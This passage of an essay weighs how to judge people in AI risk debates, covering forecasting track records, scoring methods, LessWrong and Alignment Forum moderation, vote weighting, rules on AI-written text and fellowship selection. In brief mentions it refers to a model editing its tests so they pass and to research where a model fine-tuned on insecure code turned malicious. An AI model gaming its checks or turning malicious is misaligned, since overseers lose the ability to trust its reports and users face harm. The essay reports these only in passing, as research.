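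The post describes its examples as cherry-picked and gives about a 50 per cent chance that something in it will need correcting. It also counts against Yudkowsky things he wrote at 20, which are weak evidence about him at 47. The 2008 debate is fairer evidence, because by then he had been working on AI for years and was confident of his reasons.

One defender replied that people who break new ground always have a mixed record, and that forecasting next year's events is a different activity. The critic agreed that Yudkowsky might be an unusually original thinker but saw no reason to give his probabilities unusual weight because of it. The critic was right. Yudkowsky's originality is a good reason for anyone who studies AI risk to hear him out, but readers should give his estimates extra weight only if his past estimates were better than other people's, and the examples suggest that they were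 not.

Yudkowsky has at least one good prediction on record. In February 2022 he and Paul Christiano gave their odds that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, settled on 8 per cent, while Yudkowsky said at least 16. In July 2025 systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the result depended partly on which problems were set. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had ever solved. With a slightly different set of problems, the systems might not have won gold.

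### Gwern and nostalgebraist read the same paper

In May 2020 OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model much larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, and two pseudonymous writers drew opposite conclusions within days. Gwern Branwen, who publishes long essays on statistics, psychology and technology on a personal website, took the results as support for the scaling hypothesis, the idea that neural networks gain new and more general abilities as they get bigger, without needing new algorithms. The blogger nostalgebraist called the paper disappointing and saw in GPT-3 little more than a bigger GPT-2.

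Later events favoured Gwern. Over the next few years, companies built larger models, which became much more capable. Size turned out to be only part of the explanation. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reviews recent forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). Besides training on more text, he credits rewarding models for good answers, letting them think for longer, and building software that lets them act. Gwern also gained readers far outside the forums. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose guests had included heads of AI companies, interviewed Gwern in 2024 and had someone else read the answers so that nobody could recognise Gwern's voice.

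Anyone who had stopped reading nostalgebraist after the GPT-3 post would have missed a better contribution three months later, the "logit lens" of August 2020. A language model processes text in layers and normally predicts the next word only after the last layer. The logit lens is a simple way to get earlier predictions by applying the model's final step to the numbers in an intermediate layer, so researchers can watch the prediction form from layer to layer. Because GPT-2 was free to download, readers could try the method themselves without knowing anything about its author. Academic researchers adopted it, and in 2023 Nora Belrose, Jacob Steinhardt and others showed that it worked poorly on some models and published an improved version.

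This is close to Longino's ideal of uptake, because professional researchers took a pseudonymous forum post seriously enough to find out where it failed, and credited the author. An editor also has to ask what a person has been right about, since Gwern had the better forecast of where the technology was going, while nostalgebraist had the better idea for studying it.

### A claim that nobody can score

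The pseudonymous writer janus is harder to assess. In *Simulators*, posted in September 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, janus argued that people misunderstand a model trained to predict text if they look for its goals. Such a model can continue a speech by a saint or by a murderer. The characters may have goals, but on this view the model works more like the physics of a simulated world, which produces the characters and has no goals of its own. Scott Alexander explained the idea to his much larger readership in January 2023.

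Later evidence is mixed. AI companies now train their models heavily to behave as one consistent assistant and reward them for completing tasks, so a theory of models that only predict text covers less of what present systems do. But a team led by Jan Betley found in 2025 that a model they had trained to write insecure code also became malicious on unrelated subjects. That is easier to explain if the model had learned which sort of character to play than if it had learned only a programming habit.

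*Simulators* gave no dates or probabilities, so nobody can score it as a forecast. An editor can still ask whether it suggested experiments that people would not otherwise have run, and what those experiments found. A writer whose record contains only ideas like this deserves a hearing, but has given readers no reason to defer to their forecasts.

### Olah and the difficulty of measuring uptake

Chris Olah left university without a degree and became known for his unusually clear blog posts explaining neural networks. He worked at Google's AI laboratory and at OpenAI, then co-founded Anthropic in 2021. His main subject is mechanistic interpretability. In a 2020 article in *Distill*, an online journal he had helped found, he and his colleagues claimed that a network contains features people can understand, such as curve detectors; that these features connect into circuits people can trace;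 and that similar features appear in different networks.

Researchers took up his programme enthusiastically. Newcomers to AI safety do Olah's exercises to improve their "research taste", their judgment of which questions are worth pursuing, and *How to become an AI safety researcher* recommends the exercises. By 2024 Anthropic had extracted millions of features from one of its models, many of which people could recognise. The method has also disappointed some who relied on it. According to Transformer, Google DeepMind has pulled back from part of its mechanistic interpretability work, and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in the field "misguided".

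Hendrycks attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of foundations associated with them. If he is right, the number of researchers who have followed Olah is weaker evidence for his ideas than it seems, because students go where the jobs and grants are. Longino's requirement excludes this kind of influence. Hendrycks has rival views about how to make AI safe, and he may underrate how many people found the work interesting. A reader can partly allow for the influence of money by looking at researchers who had nothing to gain. Results from independent teams that apply Olah's methods to other companies' models, and report what fails, are better evidence than another Anthropic paper or a crowded training course.

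### What a lasting pseudonym allows and prevents

A lasting pseudonym gives readers a record to judge, which an anonymous comment does not. All of nostalgebraist's posts are linked to one name, so readers can find the one expressing disappointment with GPT-3 as easily as the one introducing the logit lens. A foolish post would also damage a reputation that took years to build.

A pseudonym keeps readers from judging newcomers by their degree or employer. Prestige of this kind influenced reviewers who knew that a paper was by a Nobel laureate. The protection fades as the pseudonym becomes known. People now open an essay because Gwern wrote it, much as they would for a laureate, so a forum that wants to judge the essay alone has to hide pseudonyms as well as legal names.

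A pseudonym can also let people speak who otherwise could not. If an AI company's lawyers and press officers review every paper, an employee might publish a criticism under another name. But she could also praise her employer's products that way, and readers would not know she worked there. Transformer could report that Paul Christiano once worked at OpenAI and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving, one of the field's main funders, because both use their own names. Nobody can trace such ties for writers whose real names are unknown.

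A university or professional body cannot discipline someone it cannot identify. A pseudonymous writer who invents data may lose their reputation, but can start again the next day under a new name, and readers of the new account will not know about the old one. One person can also run several accounts. If three pseudonymous users agree with a fourth, their agreement passes Goldman's test only if they would have disagreed had the fourth been wrong, and they would not have if all four are the same person. Site administrators can sometimes detect this from log-in records, but ordinary readers cannot, and a careful person can evade the administrators.

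An editor can reduce the problem by checking a contributor's name and employer in confidence and telling readers only whether the person works for, or has invested in, an AI company. The contributor has to trust the editor to keep their identity secret. This check is unnecessary for an argument or method that readers can test themselves, such as the logit lens, but it is worth insisting on when a contributor reports private experience or asks readers to accept an estimate.

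### What forecasting records have shown

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that credentials are a poor guide to who predicts well. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Having a doctorate, long experience or access to classified information made hardly any difference to their accuracy. They also did about as well outside their specialism as within it. People who drew on many ideas predicted better than people who had one big idea, and those the media consulted most did slightly worse.

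Tetlock later helped organise forecasting tournaments that identified superforecasters by their scores alone. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Scores can therefore detect real forecasting skill.

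The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, made the most direct attempt to apply this to human extinction in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear war or pandemics. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI specialist at 3 per cent. Months of paid debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

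By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. On the ones about AI, both groups had expected much less progress than there was. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the groups had assigned to what happened.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
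| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Over all 38 questions, some of them about carbon capture and the cost of green hydrogen, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public. But a formula that extended the current trend and one that predicted no change were both more accurate than the individual forecasters, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The median of all the forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than the trend formula.

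The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about extinction, and found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. These results therefore can't help anyone choose between 0.38 per cent and 3 per cent. Skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen in 2024 may have little to do with judging whether people will keep control of AI in 2070. More of the questions will be settled in 2030, but many of the disputed decisions about AI will be made before then.

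### The forecasters who were too slow

Newer forecasts of AI progress show the same error. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports predictions that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel made in late 2025 about how well AI would do on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which the leading models had already solved three between them. GPT-5.2 had solved five, about three more than the median expert expected for 2026.

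In its spring 2026 survey the institute also asked how long a task AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of that year, measured in human working time. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised people even more. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. Experts surveyed for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the one on the Navier–Stokes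 equations, which describe how fluids flow, but nobody has yet formally validated it.

Todd scored several groups, himself included, against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. Experts had done better, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when a company head said something would happen in six months, it was sensible to expect it in six to eighteen months. Where his own formal forecasts were wrong, he had also underestimated the pace of progress. He adds that forecasters who expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now were right.

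These results should lead an editor to give less weight to superforecasters' opinions on when AI will acquire some ability, and to be more willing to hear people whom others dismissed as excitable. The results are little help in judging who is right about the danger. The heads of AI companies benefit from predicting rapid progress because it attracts investors, so they might have made the same forecasts even if progress had been slow. By Goldman's condition, their forecasts are weak evidence even when correct.

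### How many predictions are enough

People who score forecasts usually use the Brier score. For a question with a yes-or-no answer it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. On the Olympiad medal, Christiano's 8 per cent scores (0.08 − 1)², or about 0.85, and Yudkowsky's 16 per cent scores about 0.71, so Yudkowsky did better. Suppose, however, that the true chance in 2022 was 10 per cent. Over many such questions Christiano's forecast would have averaged 0.0904 and Yudkowsky's 0.0936. Christiano would have been the slightly better forecaster and lost because an unlikely thing happened.

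Differences this small take a very large number of questions to detect. Metaculus, a forecasting site, sets teams of professional forecasters against AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat the ten best systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a lead so small compared with the variation between questions that chance easily explains it. The professionals had won clearly in three earlier seasons, so the method can detect large gaps. A reader who compares two bloggers on the four or five predictions anyone remembers can learn much less. Developers can test an AI forecaster quickly by giving it only old information and asking about past events. People remember those events, so their records grow only as fast as new events happen.

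A forecaster's score also depends on how the scorer adds up the results. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of rapid progress that a group of forecasters published in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work and found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they had described. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75 per cent, and the median prediction was at 84 per cent. They explained which figure they preferred and published the others too. Few writers with a reputation to protect do this, and it counts in their favour whatever the right figure is.

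### Lucky guessers

If 1,000 writers each answered five yes-or-no questions about AI by tossing a coin, about 31 would get all five right, because each has a 1 in 32 chance. Those 31 would get podcast invitations and perhaps a book contract, and the other 969 would get little attention. A reader who discovered one of the 31 would see a perfect record and have no way of knowing about the 969 who got at least one answer wrong.

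A perfect record is still some evidence of skill if some of the writers are skilled. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 are right 80 per cent of the time and the other 950 are guessing. About 16 of the skilled writers and 30 of the guessers will get all five right, so a writer with a perfect record has about a 36 per cent chance of being skilled, compared with 5 per cent for a writer picked at random. With ten questions, about five skilled writers and one guesser would have a perfect record, and the chance would rise to about 85 per cent.

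This assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about AI often aren't. If all five effectively ask whether progress will be fast, somebody who always says yes will get all of them right or all of them wrong. The five questions then count for little more than one, and about half the people with a fixed opinion will have a perfect record. Since 2024, the people who always expected fast progress have looked best, and some of them understood why it would happen. Todd recalls only a few people who predicted AI's success in mathematics. One was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, whose July 2025 forecast the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but a single bold forecast that came true, made by a famous optimist, is the kind of record that survivorship produces.

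One person can use pseudonyms to fake a perfect record. Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible sets of answers, so someone who opens 32 accounts and gives a different set from each will have one account with every answer right, and can then delete the other 31.

The post on Yudkowsky's predictions collected only the bad ones, and his admirers collect only the good ones, so neither list shows his full record. An editor can avoid this bias by deciding which predictions to count before she looks at how they came out. She can search for everything the person predicted in, say, 2022 and 2023, preferably in archived copies, because authors can edit their old posts. She can also ask the person for a list of misses, and be wary if there are none. She can then compare the person's score with that of a simple continuation of the trend, which beat the individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament.

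### The equality test

A record of useful work is a good guide to ability because strangers can test whether a method works. A record of predictions is a weaker guide, at least when it covers only the handful of questions that most people have answered in public. Prediction records have so far failed to distinguish people who are sceptical about extinction risk from those who are worried about it. Of anything in a record, job offers and invitations depend most on money and connections, so they deserve the least weight.

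Anybody can build a public record by posting a method or registering forecasts on a site such as Metaculus. However, this takes years of mostly unpaid work, which is easier for people with savings or undemanding jobs. It also doesn't help someone who needs a decision this month. The Forecasting Research Institute is developing a short test to identify promising forecasters who have no record yet.

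People with equally good records do not get equal attention. An unknown writer who made Gwern's argument in 2020 on a blog with few readers would have the same record and almost none of the recognition. Forecasting sites treat people more equally because they score every entrant by the same formula, but entrants get no replies, and the sites score only questions with definite answers. An editor could look there for high scorers she has never heard of and ask two or three of them to explain their reasoning.

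People who fail the standard can still be heard as critics if readers use records to decide how much weight to give an estimate, not whether to read an objection. A forecaster who was wrong about GPT-3 may be right about a flaw in an experiment. The standard is also open to challenge, and the best evidence against relying on it came from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose own reputation depends on the value of forecasting.

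## Standing on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Checking a writer's record takes hours, and few forum readers do it. Most look instead at the post's score, the author's karma and whether the post has reached the AI Alignment Forum. Moderators and other users produce these signals, so a reader who relies on the signals defers to people whose judgment someone had to trust first.

### A newcomer's first post

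Suppose the software engineer who explained why a model had edited its tests wants to publish his objection on LessWrong, where he has no account. When he starts writing, he sees a notice from the moderators, who describe the site as something between a forum and a university or academic journal, and a first post as "a bit like an application". They ask new users to make their main point near the top and to address counterarguments others have already made. They may also reject a post for a mistake in reasoning that Yudkowsky warns against in the Sequences, his long series of essays.

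The moderators hold posts about AI to a particularly high standard because they receive too many to give every author feedback. They tightened the rules in 2023, when, according to LessWrong's *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, many new members seemed more interested in discussing AI than in following any particular standards of discussion.

A moderator reads a new user's first post or comment before anyone else can see it. New users can publish one post a week and three comments a day until they gain karma. One reader complained that the word "application" in the notice to new users would make people polish a first post for too long. A moderator shared the worry, since the people who read such notices most carefully may be the ones who would have written something decent anyway. He said that after a week the notice had not obviously reduced the number of submissions.

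The engineer has a good chance. He makes one point about one experiment, and any reader who knows how automated tests work can check it. His main risk is that LessWrong's regulars have often discussed models that cheat on their tests, and he may not have read those discussions.

### What the moderators turn away

If a moderator rejects the post, the engineer usually gets a reason, and the post goes into a public log. LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains why the team built the log. Moderators used to either publish weak posts for users to vote down, which cluttered the site, or block them out of sight, so nobody could catch the moderators' mistakes. The moderators say they often disagree about particular posts.

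LessWrong's moderators have published some of their standard reasons for rejection. Most concern quality, but a capable outsider could be rejected for nearly any of them.

| Standard reason | How a capable outsider could run into it |
|---|---|
| Low-quality or introductory content about AI | Makes a sound point that regulars have heard before |
| Ignores relevant earlier discussion | Knows the academic literature but not the forum's posts |
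| Misses the basics of rationality | Gives no probabilities, or argues in the style of another field |
| Unclear introduction | Saves the main point for the end |
| Confused reasoning | Uses categories that the moderator finds strange |
| Copied from a blog and not aimed at LessWrong | Wrote for other readers |
| Gratuitously offensive | Unlikely to |

In 2023 a moderator reported that the team was rejecting about nine comments a day, while two or three a day from newish users met the standard. That means roughly a fifth to a quarter were getting through. A user who looked through the log soon after it opened came away with more respect for the moderators. He found an article in Chinese, a video message for Yudkowsky, a message from someone who heard voices at night, long stories about AI and many beginners' questions.

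The mix has changed since then. In *A letter to the editor*, a new member who read the log to learn the site's etiquette was surprised by how many posts the moderators had rejected because AI had written them, or seemed to have. Another user searched the log in early 2026 and found only about twelve posts in six months that a moderator had rejected by hand for this reason. Software had made the great majority of such rejections. For comparison, the site accepted about 507 posts that February.

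These counts show how often moderators reject posts, but not how often they are wrong to do so. Anyone who suspects the moderators of bias could draw fifty rejected posts at random, remove the moderators' comments, and ask two people from outside the forum which posts deserved publication. Few journals keep a record that would allow this. Miller and Pinto worried that a community may never encounter the people it wrongly excludes. A public log of rejected posts removes part of that problem if somebody reads it.

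### What a vote is worth

Once the engineer's post is public, other users vote on it. According to LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, last updated in April 2024, an ordinary vote is worth one point, or two from a user with at least 1,000 karma. A user who feels strongly can click and hold to cast a strong vote, whose value rises much further with karma.

| User's karma | Points for a strong vote |
|---|---|
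| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 16 |

One strong vote from a user at the top of the scale counts as much as the votes of sixteen new users, and one from a user with 10,000 karma counts as much as nine. A strong downvote from the user with 10,000 karma would lower a comment by the engineer from 5 to −4. Newcomers gain voting power quickly at first, however. A user needs 1,000 karma for a strong vote of six points and another 499,000 for the remaining ten.

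In practice, the gap in voting power between established and newer users depends on how often people cast strong votes. One LessWrong user checked six weeks of his own voting and found that he had almost never cast strong votes on comments, but he often does when the community is arguing about its own norms. If other established users vote the same way, seniority matters most in the disputes where outsiders are most likely to disagree with insiders.

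The EA Forum, which effective altruists use, has the same system. In *Vote power should scale with karma*, a user with a strong vote of eight points joked that the power went to his head, and said that a couple of heavy downvotes could sink a reasonable comment on animal welfare. Another replied that weighted votes help keep moderation sustainable, and that he usually agreed when a post's score fell below zero. A participant in *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* was appalled to learn that insiders could have sixteen times an outsider's voting power. Another commenter noted that nobody on the EA Forum had 25,000 karma yet, so the largest actual ratio was nine to one by LessWrong's table.

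A LessWrong user recalls that one reason for weighting votes was to keep a sudden influx of newcomers from swamping the site's culture. This is a sensible aim for a forum that has been through several waves of publicity, but weighted votes also make the culture harder to correct when it is wrong.

Karma is a poor measure of expertise for other reasons. It accumulates over everything a person writes, so 1,000 comments that earned ten points each give a writer the same 10,000 karma as fifty posts that earned 200 each. Even if all those comments were about nutrition, the writer's strong vote on an alignment post would be worth nine points. People with a lot of karma also have the most influence over who gains it next. If they favour writers who share their views, those writers will gain voting power faster, and by Goldman's test a high score will add little evidence because the voters would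 have approved anyway.

An editor who wants to use karma should look at how a particular post scored and read the critical comments on it. An author's total karma mainly shows that they have written a lot that other users enjoyed.

### From LessWrong to the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum shares its software and database with LessWrong, and everything on it also appears on LessWrong. The engineer can publish his post on LessWrong and hope that an Alignment Forum member or an administrator promotes it, or he can submit it directly to the Alignment Forum, which promises non-members a decision within three days and at least one sentence of explanation if the answer is no. In the meantime, the post appears on LessWrong, though LessWrong's moderators presumably have to approve it too, since he is a first-time user. If the Alignment Forum accepts the post, he can answer comments there directly.

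Members of the AI Alignment Forum can post without review and can promote other people's posts and comments. When the Forum launched in 2018, it had between 50 and 100 members, who worked at organisations such as DeepMind, OpenAI, MIRI and Russell's centre at Berkeley or collaborated with people who did. The organisers planned to let one person from each of these four organisations invite others. The Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* gave the same membership figure in 2021, by which time several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts. Most people who write for the Forum are therefore not members.

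According to the FAQ, a person is likely to be invited only after several members are excited to see their work. When a newly approved member asked why he had been accepted, the moderator listed three ways in: writing good comments on LessWrong that members promoted, being someone whose name the moderator recognised for good alignment work, and attending an event whose participants the moderators thought should be members. The first two depend on ability, although recognition also depends on who a person knows. The third depends on who sent the event invitations.

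Members control whose work other researchers see, so a high bar for membership is easier to justify than it would be if membership only let people speak. But that control also means members should serve limited terms, and people who are rejected should get reasons they can dispute. The FAQ mentions no term for members.

The Alignment Forum's moderators say its purpose is to let researchers trust that everything they read there will interest them, even if some good work is left out. In a survey of early users, the 34 respondents rated their interest in theoretical alignment research at 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, in machine learning alignment research at 4.2, and in ordinary forecasting of AGI at only 2.2. A post on the forum is therefore fair evidence that its author can do alignment research, but hardly any evidence about the quality of their forecasts. Selecting posts by interest may also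 work against critics, because someone who thinks the members' shared assumptions are mistaken may write what members least want to read. Longino would say that members especially need this kind of criticism.

### The co-author who could not reply

In April 2021 Owen Shen, a member of the Alignment Forum, posted a long review of interpretability research there, with summaries of 70 papers. His co-author, a doctoral student who researched interpretability, had started writing it the previous August but could not answer comments on it because he was not a member. He described this in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021).

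The student had applied for Alignment Forum membership twice in 2020 and heard nothing. In December Shen contacted a moderator he knew, who suggested posting the review on LessWrong so that the team could promote it. Shen and the student declined, since Shen could post it directly to the Alignment Forum. The student applied a third time and again got no answer. Shortly before publication he learned through Shen that people usually became members by writing on LessWrong until the moderators noticed them. A moderator offered to promote his comments, but after the review came out the moderators still would not make him a member. They also acknowledged that nobody was responsible for admitting new members.

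The student objected mostly to the process. He had reached the moderators only because he knew someone, and it had taken him months to find out what the standard was. He thought the forum was losing people who would have contributed, and that academics who discovered how closed it was would take AI safety even less seriously. He wrote that candidates for professorships already kept quiet about the subject in their job talks because mentioning it could lose them an offer. He also found it odd that researchers had to prove themselves on a site devoted to rationality, which is a different subject with a different reputation.

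A moderator apologised. He said the application form was really a way to send in information for the next round of invitations, and that the team should have made this clearer. The student couldn't reply as a co-author because of a software bug, which the moderator promised to fix that night. He said members were more like curators than authors, and that the team invited only people with a long record of work it thought was good. When the team was planning the forum, researchers had told it almost unanimously that they would not take part in an open one, because open forums are usually so bad. For them, he said, the closed membership was "almost the full value-add". Anyone could still comment on LessWrong, and relevant, high-quality comments usually reached the Alignment Forum within a day.

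He also argued that academic discussion is closed by default, and that hardly any field conducts as much of its discussion in public. The student replied that the two of them meant different things by "closed", since reading a discussion is different from taking part in it. Anyone can submit a paper to a conference and join the discussion if it is accepted. The student thought he had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get his post onto the Alignment Forum.

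The student made the stronger case about access, and the moderator made the stronger case about curation. A field can reasonably restrict who chooses its reading, but the moderator's reasons for doing so did not excuse leaving applications unanswered.

The student most wanted to be able to ask for a post to be promoted and to learn why if it was not. He called the existing system a "waiting-and-hoping game". The moderator had argued against a submission queue because it would take a lot of work and leave authors without any response for days. By August the Alignment Forum had introduced one, with the three-day limit and the sentence of explanation, and had avoided the delay by publishing each submission on LessWrong immediately. The change gave the student most of what he had asked for, whether or not his complaint prompted it.

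### Text that AI has written

The engineer might ask an AI model to help with his post. An earlier LessWrong policy barred first-time writers from including any AI text. Established users could have AI help if they vouched for everything in the post, avoided the typical style of an AI assistant and spent at least a minute on every 50 words. In 2026 the moderators conceded that this amounted to a ban in practice. They had enforced it fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing ones.

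LessWrong's 2026 update defines AI output more carefully, as text that a model wrote, even if a person edited it afterwards, and text that a person wrote and a model then substantially revised. Authors must put such text in a marked block that names the model. Light editing, research help and code are exempt. Software checks posts for AI text and now automatically rejects those above a certain score, whether or not the author is new. The check ignores the marked blocks, but a new user whose post consists mostly of them is "pretty unlikely" to get it approved.

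The moderators' main reason is that readers treat a post as testimony. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim, the answer shouldn't be that a model wrote the sentence and the author doesn't believe it. This matters a great deal on a forum whose members pride themselves on judging arguments and ignoring credentials. A clear, detailed argument used to show that somebody had at least spent some time thinking about the subject, but with AI it no longer does. One commenter called writing a "proof-of-work" that the use of AI reduces or destroys.

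As Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher, read the new rule, several of his most popular posts would have needed the AI label, which he thought readers would take as advice to skip them. He often dictates a rough draft, has a model rewrite it in his own style and then edits the result. The moderators replied that his method was acceptable and that their detector had given all four posts he cited a score of zero. They also offered other authors in his position a private check before publication.

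This was a reasonable answer, but Nanda got it because he asked publicly and the moderators knew his work. A newcomer who read the rule as he did would probably have labelled the post, and a moderator might then have rejected it. The moderators could avoid this by adding two or three worked examples to the rule, including Nanda's.

One moderator wanted a stricter approach. He thought more than three-quarters of LessWrong's users were making a mistake if AI did a significant part of their writing. Among new users, he would trust only those who had written, or obviously could write, several posts with over 100 karma. This is partly reasonable, because someone who has written well without help is more likely to notice when a model has changed the meaning. But his colleagues reported that many high-karma users also wrongly believed they could stand behind AI-written text, though less often than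 new users did. A karma threshold would also give another privilege to users whose votes already count for more.

The rule is hardest on people who write English poorly. The announcement makes no provision for translation, so someone who drafts in Portuguese and has a model translate it will have to guess whether the result counts as AI output. In July, moderators of the EA Forum (2026) instead began labeling posts automatically based on a detector's score. They had previously asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but found that some disclosed it unnecessarily, while others claimed to have heavily edited posts they had barely touched. Automatic labeling applies equally to professors and newcomers and leaves the decision to readers, although a mistaken label could do a human author some harm.

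Under a separate LessWrong rule, AI agents that write on their own behalf need a human collaborator who puts real thought into the work and vouches for it. The moderators make an exception for an agent with little-known information that it has good reason to think would substantially improve humanity's prospects. Such an agent may post alone, even if somebody wants the information kept secret.

### The charge of insularity

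Transformer's article on the field's separation from academia and David Krueger's warning about "mount stupid" similarly argue that people on these forums talk mainly to one another and so overrate their own work.

The forums' own rules give the charge some support. Moderators may reject newcomers for ignoring discussions that LessWrong's audience already knows, and they advise linking to earlier LessWrong posts to show familiarity with those discussions. Ignorance of academic research is not among the standard reasons for rejection. A computer scientist who has never read the forum is therefore more likely to be rejected than a regular who doesn't read academic journals. This would lead forum members to rediscover existing research, a habit that researchers in natural language processing complain about.

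The reading list in the Alignment Forum's FAQ is another example. It recommends four introductory series, all by people who worked at MIRI, the Alignment Research Center or DeepMind. One reader said he had taken the list literally as a beginner, been confused by the first series, and not realised there was anything else important to read. Another noted that the list had nothing on interpretability. A moderator agreed that it needed updating and offered to use any paragraph that a reader sent in. The old list was still up in August 2026.

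Defenders of the forums reply that everything on them is public. An academic who thinks a post is naive can say so on LessWrong once a moderator has approved a first comment, which is much easier than getting a letter into a journal. Defenders can also point to nostalgebraist's logit lens, which academics read, tested and improved. But this openness helps only if critics use it. Krueger's point was that many academics wouldn't think the forums worth visiting, and the student's was that they would have to go through a website about something else to get there.

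The second defence is speed. Hobbhahn's complaint about how long conferences take is a strong argument for publishing at once. The Alignment Forum's founders said that two decades earlier they might have started a journal or a conference, but they chose a forum because it allowed faster and more thorough peer review. They were right about the speed, but users' votes are a poor substitute for a review, because nobody is required to read a post, or to read it closely before voting. A post can collect 200 points without anyone running its code. The Alignment Journal now offers researchers proper refereeing, though more slowly.

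Neither defence fully answers the criticism, which is about who takes part in the conversation. Members of the Alignment Forum could address it with little effort. When they promote a post that claims a new method, they could ask one researcher from outside the forum whether the method is new, and publish the reply beneath the post. Fewer of Krueger's colleagues would ignore a direct question about their own subject than would ignore a link to LessWrong.

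### The equality test

The three sources of standing reflect ability to different degrees. Moderators reviewing a first post judge the work itself, but also how well the writer knows the local customs. Karma measures approval, which is related to ability but also to how long someone has been contributing and whether readers agree with their opinions. Alignment Forum membership probably reflects ability best, because existing members have usually seen much of a person's work, but it also depends most on personal acquaintance.

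Among the standards for judging people on AI risk, LessWrong's is one of the most open to the public. Joining requires no fee, degree or legal name, and the moderators publish what they want along with examples of what they reject. The Alignment Forum has had a public route for posts since 2021, but becoming a member still means doing good work where members will notice it, and waiting. The student asked the moderators for an acceptance rate, or examples of records that had been good enough. Publishing short descriptions of what the last ten new members had done would take an afternoon.

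Users have less equal chances of being heard and answered. The moderators admit that they applied the old rule on AI text more strictly to newcomers, and an established user's strong downvote can push down a comment that several new users liked. A newcomer's approved post may also get no comments, since nobody has to reply. LessWrong could ask volunteers to answer any first post that has no comments after a week. It could also hide the score of a disputed comment for a day or two, so that one strong vote doesn't deter people from reading it.

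People excluded by these standards can criticise them more effectively than they could at most journals. The student could not post on the Alignment Forum, but he published his complaint on LessWrong, which the same team runs, and got a long reply and a promise to fix the bug. Someone whose posts the moderators keep rejecting is in a worse position. LessWrong suggests three ways to dispute a rejection: writing to the moderators, raising it in the monthly open thread, and publishing a post about it. A new user needs a moderator's approval for the last two, so the only sure option is a private message to the people who made the decision. A volunteer from outside the team could read those messages and the rejected posts, and tell the moderators when they had made a mistake.

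## Selection by training programmes, journals and official panels

Even if the software engineer became well known on LessWrong, that reputation would mean nothing to an employer or a minister who had never heard of the site. A place on a respected training programme, a refereed paper or a seat on an official panel means more to outsiders, and these are now the nearest things to a credential in AI risk. Some of the institutions behind them publish their selection rules, so anyone can check whether a person without a degree could qualify.

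### How MATS picks its fellows

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) runs a research fellowship of ten to twelve weeks, mostly in Berkeley and London, with mentors from companies such as Anthropic and non-profits such as Redwood Research. The winter 2027 programme gives each fellow $19,200, $24,000 of computing power, and free housing and food. On its *Autumn 2026* page, MATS sets a minimum age of 18, welcomes people of every background, and asks for no degree or earlier work on AI safety.

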